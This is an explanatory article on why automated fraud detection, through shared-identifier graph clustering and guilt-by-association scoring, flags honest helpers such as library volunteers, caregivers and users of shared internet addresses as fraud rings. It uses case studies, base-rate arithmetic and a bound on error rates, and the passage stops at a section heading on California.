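# Why automated fraud detection mistakes helpers for fraud rings, and what this means for AI agents

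## Who acts for other people, and what fraud detection looks for

Automated fraud detection uses software to pick out claims, payments and accounts that may be dishonest. Benefit agencies, tax offices, banks and online shops rely on it. Much of this software searches for one actor behind many accounts, because organised fraudsters file in bulk under other people's names. Honest people also act in other people's names, with permission. A daughter may run her father's bank account, and an accountant may file a hundred clients' tax returns. An intermediary, or helper, is a person, organisation or program that deals with a system on behalf of someone else, called the principal. AI agents, AI systems that browse, fill in forms or make payments for a user with little step-by-step direction, are also intermediaries.

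In a hypothetical but ordinary case, thirty former workers from a closed factory come to the public library on a Tuesday afternoon to claim unemployment benefit. Some have no computer, and some read little English. A volunteer who has done this before helps them one after another on a single laptop. She keeps a sign-up sheet open in a window beside the form, copies each person's name and address across, reads the questions aloud and presses submit. She creates email addresses for the six people who have none. Each claim takes about seven minutes, and by five o'clock she has gone home.

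The state agency has only its own records of the afternoon. They show thirty claims sent from one device and one internet address in under four hours. Whoever sent them knew the form well, pasted the names instead of typing them, and did not log in again afterwards. Six of the email addresses were minutes old. The form has no field for a helper, so the records don't show that a volunteer was involved.

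Commercial tools look for nearly all of this. F5's *The Impact of (Skyrocketing) Unemployment Fraud during COVID-19* (2021), a security company's advertisement for its fraud engine, lists many applications from one device, quick and practised form-filling, copied and pasted personal details, constant reference to another window, and several applications with no later login. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another seller, counts the age of an email account as a risk factor, according to *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. These signs fit the volunteer as well as they fit a criminal working through a list of stolen identities, and F5 gives no figure for how often honest claims show them.

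### Who the helpers are

Many Chileans still turn to other people for help with online government procedures, even though the state has digitised 89% of its procedures and 94% of households have internet access. *The Missing Link* (Toro-Maureira, Olivares and colleagues, 2025) reports a face-to-face survey of 1,200 people from 2023. Asked whom they had turned to for help with these procedures, 42% named a son or daughter, 25% another relative, 23% a friend and 20% a neighbour. Only 7% named a civil servant. Nearly 46% had never used ClaveÚnica, the digital identity that such procedures require. More than a third of the respondents lived in rural communities, so the national shares may be somewhat lower. People depend on this help because of weak digital skills, poor connections, and fewer counters where an official could do the job.

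Family caregivers are probably the largest group. The United States has 63 million of them, according to *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) from AARP, the association for older Americans. Deseret News (2026) reported a Pew survey in which one adult in ten was caring for an ageing parent. The most common tasks were errands, housework and home repairs, but many caregivers also managed the parent's health care or finances, which involves using the parent's accounts.

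Libraries do this work partly because governments send people there. According to an article in Public Libraries Online, a publication of the American Public Library Association, the food stamp program, the Department of Labor and the disaster agency FEMA had all explicitly referred people to libraries to complete forms and file for benefits. Australian library staff gave Public Libraries Victoria a similar account. They sit with older applicants, explain each question, and set up the email address needed to submit the form. One elderly couple needed half a day to renew their passports.

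Language barriers also make people depend on others. *Designed to Exclude* (2022), by the legal advocacy group NCLEJ, criticised New York for not translating its unemployment website, application and weekly certification forms, and described the resulting burden on nonprofits. Interpreters then end up filling in forms. Shelters and social service agencies let people who have no postal address use theirs. Tax preparers are paid for knowing rules that most people deal with once a year, and childminding agencies often handle parents' subsidy paperwork. A corner shop may let regular customers take groceries on credit until their benefits arrive, because no bank would lend them forty dollars.

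Sometimes people share only a machine or a connection. *GuardSec* (2026) describes a fraud-checking web service for African users and compares its visitors' internet addresses with AbuseIPDB, a public database of addresses that people have reported for abuse. It reports that 4.2% of the addresses had an abuse score above zero, and that most of these belonged to shared networks such as university campuses and cyber-cafés. A student who logs on there uses an address whose score reflects what earlier users did.

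### Three ways of looking for fraud

Anomaly detection flags unusual events, such as someone using a fuel card twice in one day. That example comes from Network Rail, the British rail infrastructure body, where finance staff supply context before the counter-fraud team investigates. Unusual events are often innocent, and a long journey would explain using the card twice.

Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person and treats differences as possible fraud or error. For example, a college may claim money for training an apprentice when the tax office has no record of the apprentice's job. England's Department for Education has made this comparison for more than 250,000 new apprenticeships since August 2024. The National Audit Office reported that, for 7% of them, the department was still planning work to establish whether discrepancies came from mismatched data or from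 real fraud and error. Mismatches can arise without anyone lying. *Four Recommendations to Address Race and Inequity in Identity Fraud Detection*, by U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps American governments with technology, gives the examples of a system that cuts a name off after ten letters in one place and fifteen in another, and of a woman who is Graciela on her birth certificate and Grace on her driver's licence.

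Fraud detection software links accounts to find organised groups, such as twelve benefit claims under twelve names that all pay into one bank account. A detail that the accounts have in common is called a shared identifier, and it may be a device, an internet address, a postal address, a phone number or a bank account. The linked accounts are called a cluster. Software can also link accounts that behave similarly. It can link claims even if none of them looks odd on its own. The thirty library claims would form a cluster around the laptop even if they all agreed with the tax records.

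### Why agencies look for groups

For a long time American unemployment offices had little use for linking claims to one another. U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity* explains that they had built their systems to catch individual claimants who lied or made mistakes. In 2020 Congress put large sums into unemployment benefits, and criminal rings filed claims under stolen identities. Most data matching misses such claims because the name, Social Security number and work history belong to a real person and agree with the official record. Details repeated across claims can expose the thief. In May 2020 a federal investigator complained to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, that many states lacked the controls to notice several applications with the same internet address or bank account. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud in unemployment insurance* (2021)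 records that California let through more than 1,700 claims from a single address.

The losses were large, but their exact size is unknown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Labor Department replied that the GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the outset. By May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Because fraudulent payments are rarely recovered, agencies have a strong reason to stop a suspicious group of claims before paying it.

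In Britain, five members of a gang pleaded guilty over more than £50 million in false claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Members of Britain's biggest benefit fraud gang convicted* calls this the largest benefit fraud in England and Wales. A decade earlier, a scheme that the press named the "Bulgarian fraud" had a similar effect on politics in the Netherlands. Linking applications is a sensible response to this sort of crime, because a caseworker who reads one forged application at a time may never notice the thousands of others.

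The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 22-21, Change 2* (2023) strongly recommends that states recognise individual devices, score claims for fraud risk, and look for phone numbers, postal addresses, email addresses and bank details that recur across claims. The same letter describes grants for "navigators", who help workers learn about unemployment insurance and apply for it. The department was therefore paying for helpers while recommending checks that could easily flag a busy helper. It also said that legitimate claims being wrongly flagged was a common barrier for people entitled to benefits.

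### Honest helpers, rule-breakers and crooks

The library volunteer is an honest helper. Her principals are real, they know what she is sending, and what she sends is true.

Other helpers break a rule without defrauding anyone. Toro-Maureira and colleagues describe Chile's ClaveÚnica as personal and non-transferable, so a son who signs in with his mother's key while she is in the next room breaks its terms. He has taken nothing, and her claim is as valid as if she had typed it herself. Banking has many helpers like him. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), in its work on families and elder abuse, cites a 2022 study by Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers that calls relatives and friends who help older adults with their banking "unofficial proxies". An agency or a bank may have good reason to stop the practice, since a thief could have the mother's password too, but the remedy is a proper way to authorise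 the son.

A dishonest helper can also have honest clients. For example, a form-filler might add two invented children to each application and keep part of the extra money, while clients who cannot read the form sign it in good faith. Flagging the cluster catches a real fraud, but it also flags every client, and the clients are victims or at least bystanders. An agency that investigates no further will pursue them for money that the form-filler took.

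These cases can look identical on the surface, and criminals take advantage of that. Planet Radio's *London gang convicted after claiming more than £50m in Universal Credit* reported that the British gang ran a business that claimed to help people apply for benefits and obtain a National Insurance number. The gang used forged payslips and landlords' letters, and resubmitted applications until one succeeded. The claimants are harder to classify. Some of the identities were stolen. But thousands of Bulgarians also travelled to London to make claims, often at the gang's expense, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of phones and bags of cash*. It is impossible to tell from a shared address how much each of them understood.

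To tell a helper from a fraud ring, an investigator has to look beyond the shared identifier and check whether the claimants exist, whether their claims are true, and who ended up with the money. If thirty people's benefits go to thirty separate bank accounts, that is evidence that the volunteer who helped them is honest. But payments into a helper's own account don't prove fraud, because a caregiver may properly receive an infirm parent's benefits that way.

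### Flags and determinations

A flag is a detection system's mark that an account, claim or transaction may be fraudulent. A determination is the official decision that fraud or a debt exists. All thirty library claims are honest, so if the agency's software flags them all, the agency has thirty false positives, meaning honest cases that were flagged.

People often confuse precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, with the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. Both are hard to measure. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double to $100–$135 Billion* puts GAO's pandemic estimate at 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid, but the share of claims may differ from the share of money. For all federal spending, GAO's *Combating Fraud*, from July 2026, gives a range of 3 to 7 percent. Measuring precision is further complicated by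 people who give up after being flagged. The Labor Department's 2023 letter asks states to record claims abandoned during identity checks separately from confirmed fraud and false positives. A state that counted every abandoned claim as prevented fraud would make its software look more precise than it is.

American rules on unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal law, distinguish unusually clearly between flagging someone and deciding that they were overpaid or committed fraud. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), a state that gets a "hit" from comparing databases must check the information independently, contact the person and allow a reasonable time for an answer before deciding that it has overpaid them. It must give the decision in writing, with the facts, the reasons and the right to appeal. Agency staff, not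 an automated system, must make any finding of fraud, because it depends on credibility and intent. The department's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, a set of questions and answers, adds that a state cannot verify a hit by checking it against another database. It has to ask a different kind of source, such as the employer or the claimant.

Despite this protection, a state may stop payment when a claimant doesn't answer a request for information, even if the original suspicion was wrong. Six of the people in the library could miss such a request, because a volunteer made their email accounts on Tuesday and they may never check them.

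A fraud flag can also harm people before anyone determines whether they committed fraud. In the autumn of 2020, California's unemployment agency froze 693,000 claims on suspicion of fraud. LAist (2020), a Los Angeles news outlet, could not establish how many were legitimate, but 29,000 of the claimants had already sent in documents to prove their identity. The agency promised to restore payments quickly to anyone it verified.

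## How software joins accounts into groups and scores them

Fraud detection software starts from a log, a table in which each row records the account, time, action, device and internet address for one event. Other tables hold phone numbers, postal addresses and bank details. None of these tables has a column for groups, so the software infers the groups from recurring values.

### From records to clusters

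The software can link two accounts that share an identifier. The accounts and links form a graph, which in mathematics is a set of points with lines between them. In the simplest method, a cluster is a connected component, a set of accounts in which a chain of links, sometimes a long one, leads from any member to any other. If Ahmed shares a device with Beth, and Beth shares a bank account with Carlos, all three are in one component, although Ahmed and Carlos share no identifier.

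Finding the components takes little computing. The program starts with each account in its own group, then reads through the links and merges the two groups that each link connects. It reads each link only once, so the method works for tens of millions of accounts. But a single link merges two groups however large they are, and whether the link is certain or doubtful.

The groups depend heavily on which coincidences the software counts as links. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (Wu and Chen, 2021) describes a system for an online shop that links two accounts if they use the same internet address within 30 seconds of each other. To limit the number of links, the system joins each account only to the next one to use the address. Thirty accounts that used one address in quick succession would get 29 links instead of 435, and would still form one cluster.

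Meituan, a large Chinese retail platform, has a more demanding rule for catching people who abuse its discounts. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software links two customers who buy the same products on the same day and also share another detail, which may be the area they ordered from, a promotional link, the recipient or the local dealer.

### Strong and weak links

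Two accounts that pay into the same bank account are more likely to belong to one person than two accounts that used the same café's wifi. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system, built for a major payment platform, that uses this difference. The system joins accounts with a "hard link" if they share a phone number, email address, payment card, national identity number or bank account, and with a "soft link" if they share an internet address, browser cookie or device fingerprint (technical details, such as the browser and screen resolution, that together help to identify a machine).

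The system merges all accounts that hard links connect into one unit, a "super-node", and from then on treats the unit as a single actor. Then it adds up the soft links between units. The weight of the connection between units i and j is

w(i, j) = Σ w(u, v),

where the sum runs over every pair of accounts, u in unit i and v in unit j, that have a soft link. Each type of soft link counts once per pair of accounts within a 90-day period. Two people who used one laptop can therefore score three points, for the fingerprint, the cookie and the internet address, although all three come from the same machine.

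An algorithm called LINE next turns each unit's position in the graph into a list of 128 numbers. Units that link to each other, or that have many neighbours in common, get similar lists. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds clusters where many lists lie close together and sets isolated units aside. The operator does not have to guess how many fraud rings there are. The system then ranks the clusters by a risk score that combines signs of fraud with the cluster's size and density, and analysts examine them before the platform acts.

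Liu tried this on 90 days of records covering 25 million accounts with 43 million links. Merging reduced them to 7.7 million units with 21 million links. The clusters contained about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as clusters built from hard links alone. Liu describes the precision as high but gives no figure, so readers can't tell how many honest accounts the clusters also contained.

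About 68% of the merged units held a single account and 23% held between two and five, while the largest held 847. Even if every unit of two to five accounts held five, more than ten million accounts, over two fifths of the total, would be in units of six or more. Either a great many of the platform's users have at least six accounts each, or the hard links have joined different people and the system has treated them as one.

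Liu acknowledges that a hard link can connect separate people, since families share phone numbers, and the paper suggests that future versions give hard links a probability instead of treating them as certain. Soft links can also be accidental, as when strangers use the same public wifi. The paper lists internet cafés and shared workplaces among the causes of missed fraud, because a fraudster who uses the same machines as many honest customers blends in with them. Those customers can also look like fraudsters, because they are now close to one in the graph. Other frauds escape because each account has its own device, or because a ring rotates its devices and breaks up into fragments, so a careful criminal can leave fewer links than a family that shares phones.

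The paper also recommends that flagged users be able to dispute decisions, and that platforms check whether the clusters disproportionately include members of particular groups.

### What raises a cluster's score

The simplest measure is the size of the cluster. Wu and Chen's online shop treated every account in a cluster of ten or more as risky. The system flagged 70,086 of about 1.2 million accounts, and a commercial risk service had also flagged 69,532 of those.

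The time window sets how close together two accounts' activity must be for the software to link them. When Wu and Chen widened it, precision dropped sharply, because honest customers became more likely to use the same address within the period. The library volunteer's thirty unemployment claims were seven minutes apart. If the log records only the moment of submission, a 30-second window links none of them, while a one-hour window links all thirty. If the log also records when someone opens the form, even the short window may link them, because each person sits down as soon as the previous one gets up.

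Software can also score a group by how similar its members are. Wu and Chen also studied a company that paid a bonus to any customer who invited ten new ones. They grouped accounts by who had invited whom, and looked for long chains of invitations, several accounts on one device, bonuses that went to someone else, and members who had all invited nearly the same number of people. This last rule is weak here because honest customers also have a reason to stop at ten. Without the similarity rule, the number of flagged accounts fell from 33,346 to 25,760.

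Their reported precision for this campaign was 94.7%. However, they used risk scores from the Chinese technology company Tencent to decide which accounts were really fraudulent, so the figure measures how well two automated systems agree. Both systems might wrongly flag a shop assistant who signed up customers on her own phone, and that shared mistake would count as a correct detection.

What precision means also depends on whom the operator counts as a fraudster. Meituan's system reached 93.15% precision. Li and colleagues studied 315 reported cases involving 5,373 people, and found that organisers gave ordinary customers cash or gifts to order discounted oil, milk and beer for resale. Dealers who wanted sales bonuses also enlisted friends and relatives to place orders. Often the recruits did not know the platform's rules. Under Meituan's labels, flagging someone who ordered a crate of beer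 as a favour counts as correct. The paper puts the platform's losses at about $10 million a year, but we can infer little from the precision figure about how many of these customers meant to cheat.

Activity alone is poor evidence of manipulation. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested this by inserting fake manipulation campaigns into old Amazon reviews. For every manipulating account, they created an honest twin that reviewed the same items at the same times. A score based on how often an account took part could not separate the twins. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen manipulating account above a randomly chosen honest one, was 0.5, which is chance level.

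Their alternative starts with the outcome, before looking at who took part. For each item and period, the method measures how far the spread of star ratings differs from the item's usual spread, then subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. The result, d, is positive if the ratings look distorted and averages zero if they do not. An account's score is the sum of d over all its reviews. For a busy honest reviewer, the positive and negative values tend to cancel out, while an account that keeps reviewing items when their ratings are distorted gets a high score. This score separated the twins with an ROC-AUC of 0.744, which is well above chance but would still produce many errors. The principle suits helpers, who are busy because helping is their job. A benefit agency would need its own measure of harm in place of star ratings, such as how often employers dispute the claims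 that come from a device.

### One laptop, thirty clients and one fraudster

Suppose one of the thirty people who used the library laptop filed a claim in his cousin's name, and the agency has confirmed it. The agency must now decide what his fraud implies about the other 29.

One method is to flag the whole cluster if any member is fraudulent. Blumenfeld's *Exploring fraud detection with Neo4j & Graph Data Science*, a tutorial from a company that sells graph databases, teaches it. The program links users by rules, finds the connected components, and flags everyone in a component that contains an already flagged account. At the library, it flags 29 honest people and one fraudster.

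This is guilt by association, which treats an account as more suspicious because of the accounts it is linked to. The rule is reasonable when a cluster consists of one person's accounts, because someone who has lied in one account may well have lied in the others. It fails when a cluster consists of a helper's clients, because the graph has the same shape even though their only connection is that the same person helped them.

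A gentler rule scores an account by the share of its neighbours who are confirmed fraudsters. Each honest client has 29 neighbours, one of them a confirmed fraudster, so each scores 1/29, or about 3%. Someone whose only link is a bank account shared with the fraudster scores 100%. With a threshold of, say, 50%, the agency would flag that person and none of the library clients.

Adding ratios together can bring the suspicion back. The later part of Neo4j's tutorial gives each identifier a fraud ratio and ranks people by the sum of their identifiers' ratios. If the laptop's ratio is 1/30, then its cookie and the library's internet address, which the same thirty people used, also have that ratio. Each client's total becomes 3/30, or 10%, because one afternoon's work is counted three times. The tutorial partly guards against this by also setting a limit on the average ratio, to exclude people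 who merely have many widely shared identifiers.

The score also depends on whether the software averages over confirmed fraud or over earlier flags. If the agency has already applied the first rule and stored all thirty flags as if they were confirmed fraud, every client's neighbours are 100% suspicious, and the next run would count those mistaken flags as evidence.

However, averaging can also miss real rings. A ring might send thirty false claims from one laptop, and when the agency confirms that the first is false, the other 29 also have an average of 1/29. The rule that spares the library's clients would let this ring through. To tell the two laptops apart, the agency has to check more of the claims and record which ones are honest as well as which are false.

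*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) describes a card payment system with a "ring mode", which reduces a device's details to a code and stores how many transactions with that code later proved fraudulent and how many proved legitimate. A laptop with one fraud and 29 legitimate claims would then look very different from a laptop with one fraud and nothing else. But the code combines the device model, operating system, browser and screen resolution with two anonymised fields, so identical library laptops might share a record unless those two fields differ.

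In a test on real online transactions, 300 frauds belonged to rings. The main model caught 157 of them, and ring mode raised the number to 170 but also flagged about four more honest transactions. Bourla also simulated sharing the codes among ten banks. Of the 39 ring transactions made after another bank had confirmed the ring, banks acting alone caught 19 and banks sharing records caught 28. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly recorded a helper's device as fraudulent, the other banks would receive that record.

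Delays limit this approach. About 78% of the ring transactions happened before any bank had confirmed the ring, even when confirmation took only one day. With a seven-day delay, the share rose to 89%. A record of honest use also takes time to build up, so the laptop may have no history at all on the afternoon of the library session.

### How two sisters join two helpers' clients

Ana is one of the library's thirty clients. Her sister Rosa claims the same benefit with help from a worker at a community centre across town, who assists forty people on the centre's computer. The sisters live together and give the same phone number on their forms. Nobody else at the library is connected to the centre.

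A program that looks for connected components now merges the two groups into one cluster of seventy accounts. The laptop links the library clients to one another, the centre's computer links the centre's clients, and the phone number links Ana to Rosa. If the software flags a cluster whenever any member is fraudulent, the man who used his cousin's name now causes 69 false positives, forty of them among people who have never been to the library. A rule based on size would also score the merged cluster higher than either group alone.

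Averaging over neighbours limits the damage. Rosa's neighbours are her sister and the 39 other clients of the centre, and none of them is a confirmed fraudster, so her score is zero. The result of Liu's method is less certain. It would treat Ana and Rosa as a single actor because of the phone, and this actor would have soft links to both groups. HDBSCAN might still keep the groups apart, since it looks for dense regions and can set aside units that bridge two clusters. But the sisters would remain one actor with two names and two claims for the same benefit, which is how a person with a false identity would look.

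### Shared internet addresses

Wu and Chen defend their rule by arguing that two honest accounts will very rarely have the same internet address, especially within a short time. They allow an exception for holidays such as Thanksgiving, when neighbours may shop on the same site at once. For many internet users, though, sharing an address is normal all year.

IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had exhausted their reserves by the early 2010s. Many internet providers now put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one public address, a technique called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Unlike people who sign up for a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their address, these customers do not choose the arrangement and usually do not know about it.

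Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, set out to measure the consequences. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) describes how the company found the shared addresses. Networks do not announce them, so the researchers first had to assemble known examples. They collected traceroutes, which list the machines a message passes through, from more than 9,000 measurement points around the world. If an address from a block reserved for CGNAT appeared between the home network and the public internet, the connection was probably shared. They also looked for terms such as "cgnat" in the names providers give their addresses, and consulted registration records. Providers often maintain these by hand and let them go out of date, so the researchers checked customer and market reports to see whether each provider used CGNAT. For VPNs and similar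 services, they took addresses from public directories and bought subscriptions to see which addresses they received.

Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues report in *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a workshop presentation of the same work, that this produced 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses and 878,560 addresses with a single subscriber. They trained a machine-learning model on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest. The model classified 98% of the test addresses correctly, and most of its errors were VPN addresses misclassified as CGNAT.

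The researchers found that the diversity of traffic distinguishes a shared address better than its volume does. A scanning program on a rented server can send a huge number of requests, but they look much alike. Thousands of households behind one address use many browsers and kinds of connection, and visit largely unrelated websites. The model therefore used the variety of browser descriptions, encryption settings and destinations as well as the number of requests. It also used features of neighbouring addresses, because providers usually assign CGNAT addresses in large blocks while VPN addresses are more scattered. These features contributed most to the result.

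Cloudflare then compared how much of the traffic from each kind of address its own software classified as coming from bots. The median rates were almost identical, at 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. On average, shared addresses looked more human, with a mean rate of 7% compared with 13.1%, because some unshared addresses carry only bot traffic, while most shared addresses stay below 15%. These rates come from Cloudflare's own bot scores, which may contain errors, but its customers can base their filtering rules on the same scores.

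Even so, websites limited the traffic of CGNAT addresses three times as often. Rate limiting slows or blocks an address that sends too many requests, and Cloudflare's customers, the website owners, set the limits. Giotsas and colleagues report that CGNAT addresses send proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. A thousand households sharing an address can therefore easily exceed a limit designed for one household, even if nobody misbehaves. This mainly affects poorer regions, because early internet users in North America and Europe received most of the addresses. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT, and in Africa more people share each address.

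A fraud team could use these results to give less weight to an address that many varied devices use. This would help people who share a connection more than people who share a machine. The library laptop has one browser and one set of encryption settings, and it visits one website repeatedly, so by Cloudflare's measures it looks more like a scanning program than a neighbourhood sharing a connection. The variety is in the claims, which contain thirty work histories and perhaps thirty bank accounts.

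### Shared postal addresses and who gets flagged

Postal addresses raise the same problem. An agency looking for false claims may flag every address with more than a certain number of claims. If it sets that limit too low, it will also flag large families.

Some counts include groups as small as two applicants. SBA OIG, the inspector general of the U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA), examined emergency loans that the SBA had approved by the end of July 2020. It found $62.7 billion in loans to groups of 2 to 245 applicants who shared an internet address, email address, bank account or business postal address. A group of 245 deserves an investigation, but a group of two could be a couple with two small businesses in one house, and a larger group could be the clients of an accountant who files from the office.

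Human review removed much of the initial suspicion of fraud in the SBA's pandemic programmes. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) reports that more than $400 billion in applications, loans and grants carried some sign of possible fraud. After more than 3.4 million reviews by staff, the agency expected to classify about $36 billion of the money it had paid out as probably fraudulent. Comparing the two sums does not show how often the flags were right, because the larger one includes applications that the agency never paid. SBA compared an early warning to an airport metal detector, which often goes off for something harmless. The agency and its inspector general have also had different incentives, since the agency was defending its record and the inspector general looks for weaknesses.

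For unemployment benefits, U.S. Digital Response's *Find and mitigate inequitable impact of identity fraud detection flags* explains who is likely to exceed a limit on claims from one address. Families of colour and families with foreign-born members more often live in multigenerational households, where several adults may lose their jobs in the same month. Shelters that lend clients their address can exceed the limit too. Software that ignores apartment numbers counts one claim from each of forty flats in a block as forty claims from one address.

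The organisation recommends that agencies take such households into account when they set the threshold, and compare full addresses, including the floor and apartment number. It also advises them to "clear" in advance the addresses of shelters and similar places that many claimants use. A criminal could put a shelter's address on false claims, but an agency can reduce this risk by ignoring only the shared address and still checking everything else, such as whether the claims all pay into one bank account.

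U.S. Digital Response also wants location to contribute to a wider risk score and not to decide a case by itself. Agencies often look up where an internet address is and treat a claim from another state as suspicious. But the databases go out of date, and a mobile phone's traffic can appear to come from several places at once. People who use a friend's or a library's computer may also seem to move from week to week. This affects Black and Latino adults in the United States more, because they are 25% less likely than white adults to own a laptop or desktop computer. A wider score can still flag someone who borrows a computer, lives in a crowded household and has a new email address, because poverty makes all three more likely.

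People who are flagged need a way to clear themselves, but states commonly ask for photo identification, which poor people, Black people and people who have been in prison are less likely to have. U.S. Digital Response recommends that every claimant be able to reach a staff member and agree on another way to prove who they are.

According to U.S. Digital Response, data show that systems flag people of colour for identity fraud more often, with no evidence that they commit it more often. It does not say how large the difference is. The factors it describes, which are household size, computer ownership and identity documents, make the difference plausible, but an agency would have to compare confirmed outcomes across groups to learn how much each contributes.

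Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the fraud-control algorithms of the Danish benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark. One of them, Really Single, predicts whether people who receive pension or childcare benefits have a partner they have not declared. Its inputs include "unusual" or "atypical" living arrangements, terms that Amnesty International says are not clearly defined. Amnesty International considers several groups at risk, including married people who live apart because of a disability and migrant families with several generations under one roof. An elderly man who moves in with a daughter who looks after him could belong to the second group.

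## Why so many flagged claims turn out to be honest

A sign of fraud can be twenty times as common among fraudsters as among honest people, and most of the people who show it can still be honest. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 990,000 are honest. Suppose too that 60% of the fraudulent claims, but only 3% of the honest ones, come from a device that other claimants have also used. These numbers are invented, but most investigators would be glad to have a sign that good.

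If the agency flags every claim from a shared device, it flags 6,000 fraudulent claims and 29,700 honest ones. Its precision is about 17%, meaning that about five of every six flagged claims are honest.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer in one step. Before anyone checks the device, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A shared device is 20 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (60% divided by 3%), so the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Better software can raise that factor of 20, but the starting odds depend on how common fraud is among the people making claims.

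The same sign can therefore work well in one programme and badly in another. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that fraud may have taken as little as $100 million, or 0.3%, of the $35 billion California paid in regular state benefits during the pandemic. The state administration suspected fraud in $18.7 billion, or 13%, of the $146 billion paid in temporary federal benefits. If these shares of money were also shares of claims, the shared-device rule would have a precision of about 5% in the state programme and 75% in the federal one. An agency that adopts a rule in an emergency and keeps it afterwards should expect its precision to fall sharply, even if the software stays the same.

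The 3% is also an average over very different people. Among those who claim at a public library, nearly all honest claims come from shared devices, so a shared device there is almost no evidence of fraud.

### Counting one helper twice

An agency that knows this may look for a second sign before it acts. Suppose the second sign is that many claims list identical working hours, which is also true of 60% of fraudulent claims and 3% of honest ones. A criminal may copy the same hours into every form to save time, but the library volunteer's clients also have identical hours, because they all worked the same shift at the same factory and she entered it thirty times.

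If the software treats the two signs as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. This assumes that only 3% of the 29,700 honest people with a shared device (891) also have identical hours, compared with 3,600 of the 6,000 fraudsters.

But suppose that whoever fills in forms on a shared device always enters the same hours, so the two signs always appear together. Then all 29,700 honest claims have both signs, as do all 6,000 fraudulent ones, and the precision is still 17%. Counting the second sign as separate evidence would raise the software's estimate of fraud to four in five of these claims, when five in six are honest.

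In practice, signs of fraud usually overlap only in part. If identical hours appeared in 90% of the fraudulent shared-device claims and 80% of the honest ones, precision would rise from 17% to between 18% and 19%. The agency can learn how often the second sign appears among honest claims that already have the first only by checking such claims. A scoring system that adds separate points for the laptop's fingerprint, cookie and internet address also wrongly treats overlapping signs as independent evidence.

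A sign that helpers rarely cause is much better evidence of fraud than a shared device. Suppose half of the fraudulent shared-device claims are paid into a bank account that other claimants also use, and only 1% of the honest ones are. If the agency flagged only claims that share both a device and a bank account, it would flag 3,000 fraudulent claims and 297 honest ones, a precision of 91%. But it would miss 7,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims.

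### A limit on every rule

A rule's false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of fraudulent cases it lets through. People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the first example, the false positive rate is 3%, but 83% of the flags are wrong.

A fraud team can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If some honest groups look exactly like some fraudulent ones, no rule can reduce both to zero. A textbook result in statistics gives the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, which depends on the total variation distance between honest and fraudulent behaviour. To calculate this distance, we treat everything the software observes about a group of accounts as one pattern. The distance is the largest possible gap, for any set of patterns, between the share of fraudulent groups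 showing a pattern in the set and the share of honest groups doing so. It is 0 if honest and fraudulent groups show every pattern equally often, and 1 if they have no pattern in common.

Any rule amounts to a choice of which patterns to flag. Suppose a rule flags a share f of the honest groups and a share c of the fraudulent ones. Its miss rate is 1 − c, so its two error rates add up to f + 1 − c, which is 1 − (c − f). Since c − f cannot be larger than the distance d,

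false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d.

For example, suppose the software examines laptops that have each sent thirty claims, and the only thing it knows about them is the average time per claim. These shares are invented:

| Average time per claim | Honest helpers | Fraud rings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 20% | 40% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 50% | 45% |
| Over 10 minutes | 30% | 15% |

Flagging every laptop that takes under five minutes flags 20% of helpers and misses 60% of rings. These error rates add up to 80%, the lowest total possible, because the share of rings flagged can exceed the share of helpers flagged by at most 20 percentage points. Flagging every laptop that takes under ten minutes flags 70% of helpers and misses 15% of rings, for a slightly worse total of 85%. Flagging laptops at random would give a total of 100%.

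More data and a better algorithm can bring a rule closer to the limit but not past it. Only a new kind of observation that differs between helpers and rings can increase the distance between them. If claims from a shared device always list identical working hours, checking the hours adds nothing. Phoning some of the claimants might add a lot, because a helper's clients can describe the afternoon at the library, while victims of identity theft have never heard of the claim. Rings can also deliberately reduce the distance by behaving like helpers, as the London benefit fraud gang did.

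### California stops 1.1 million claims

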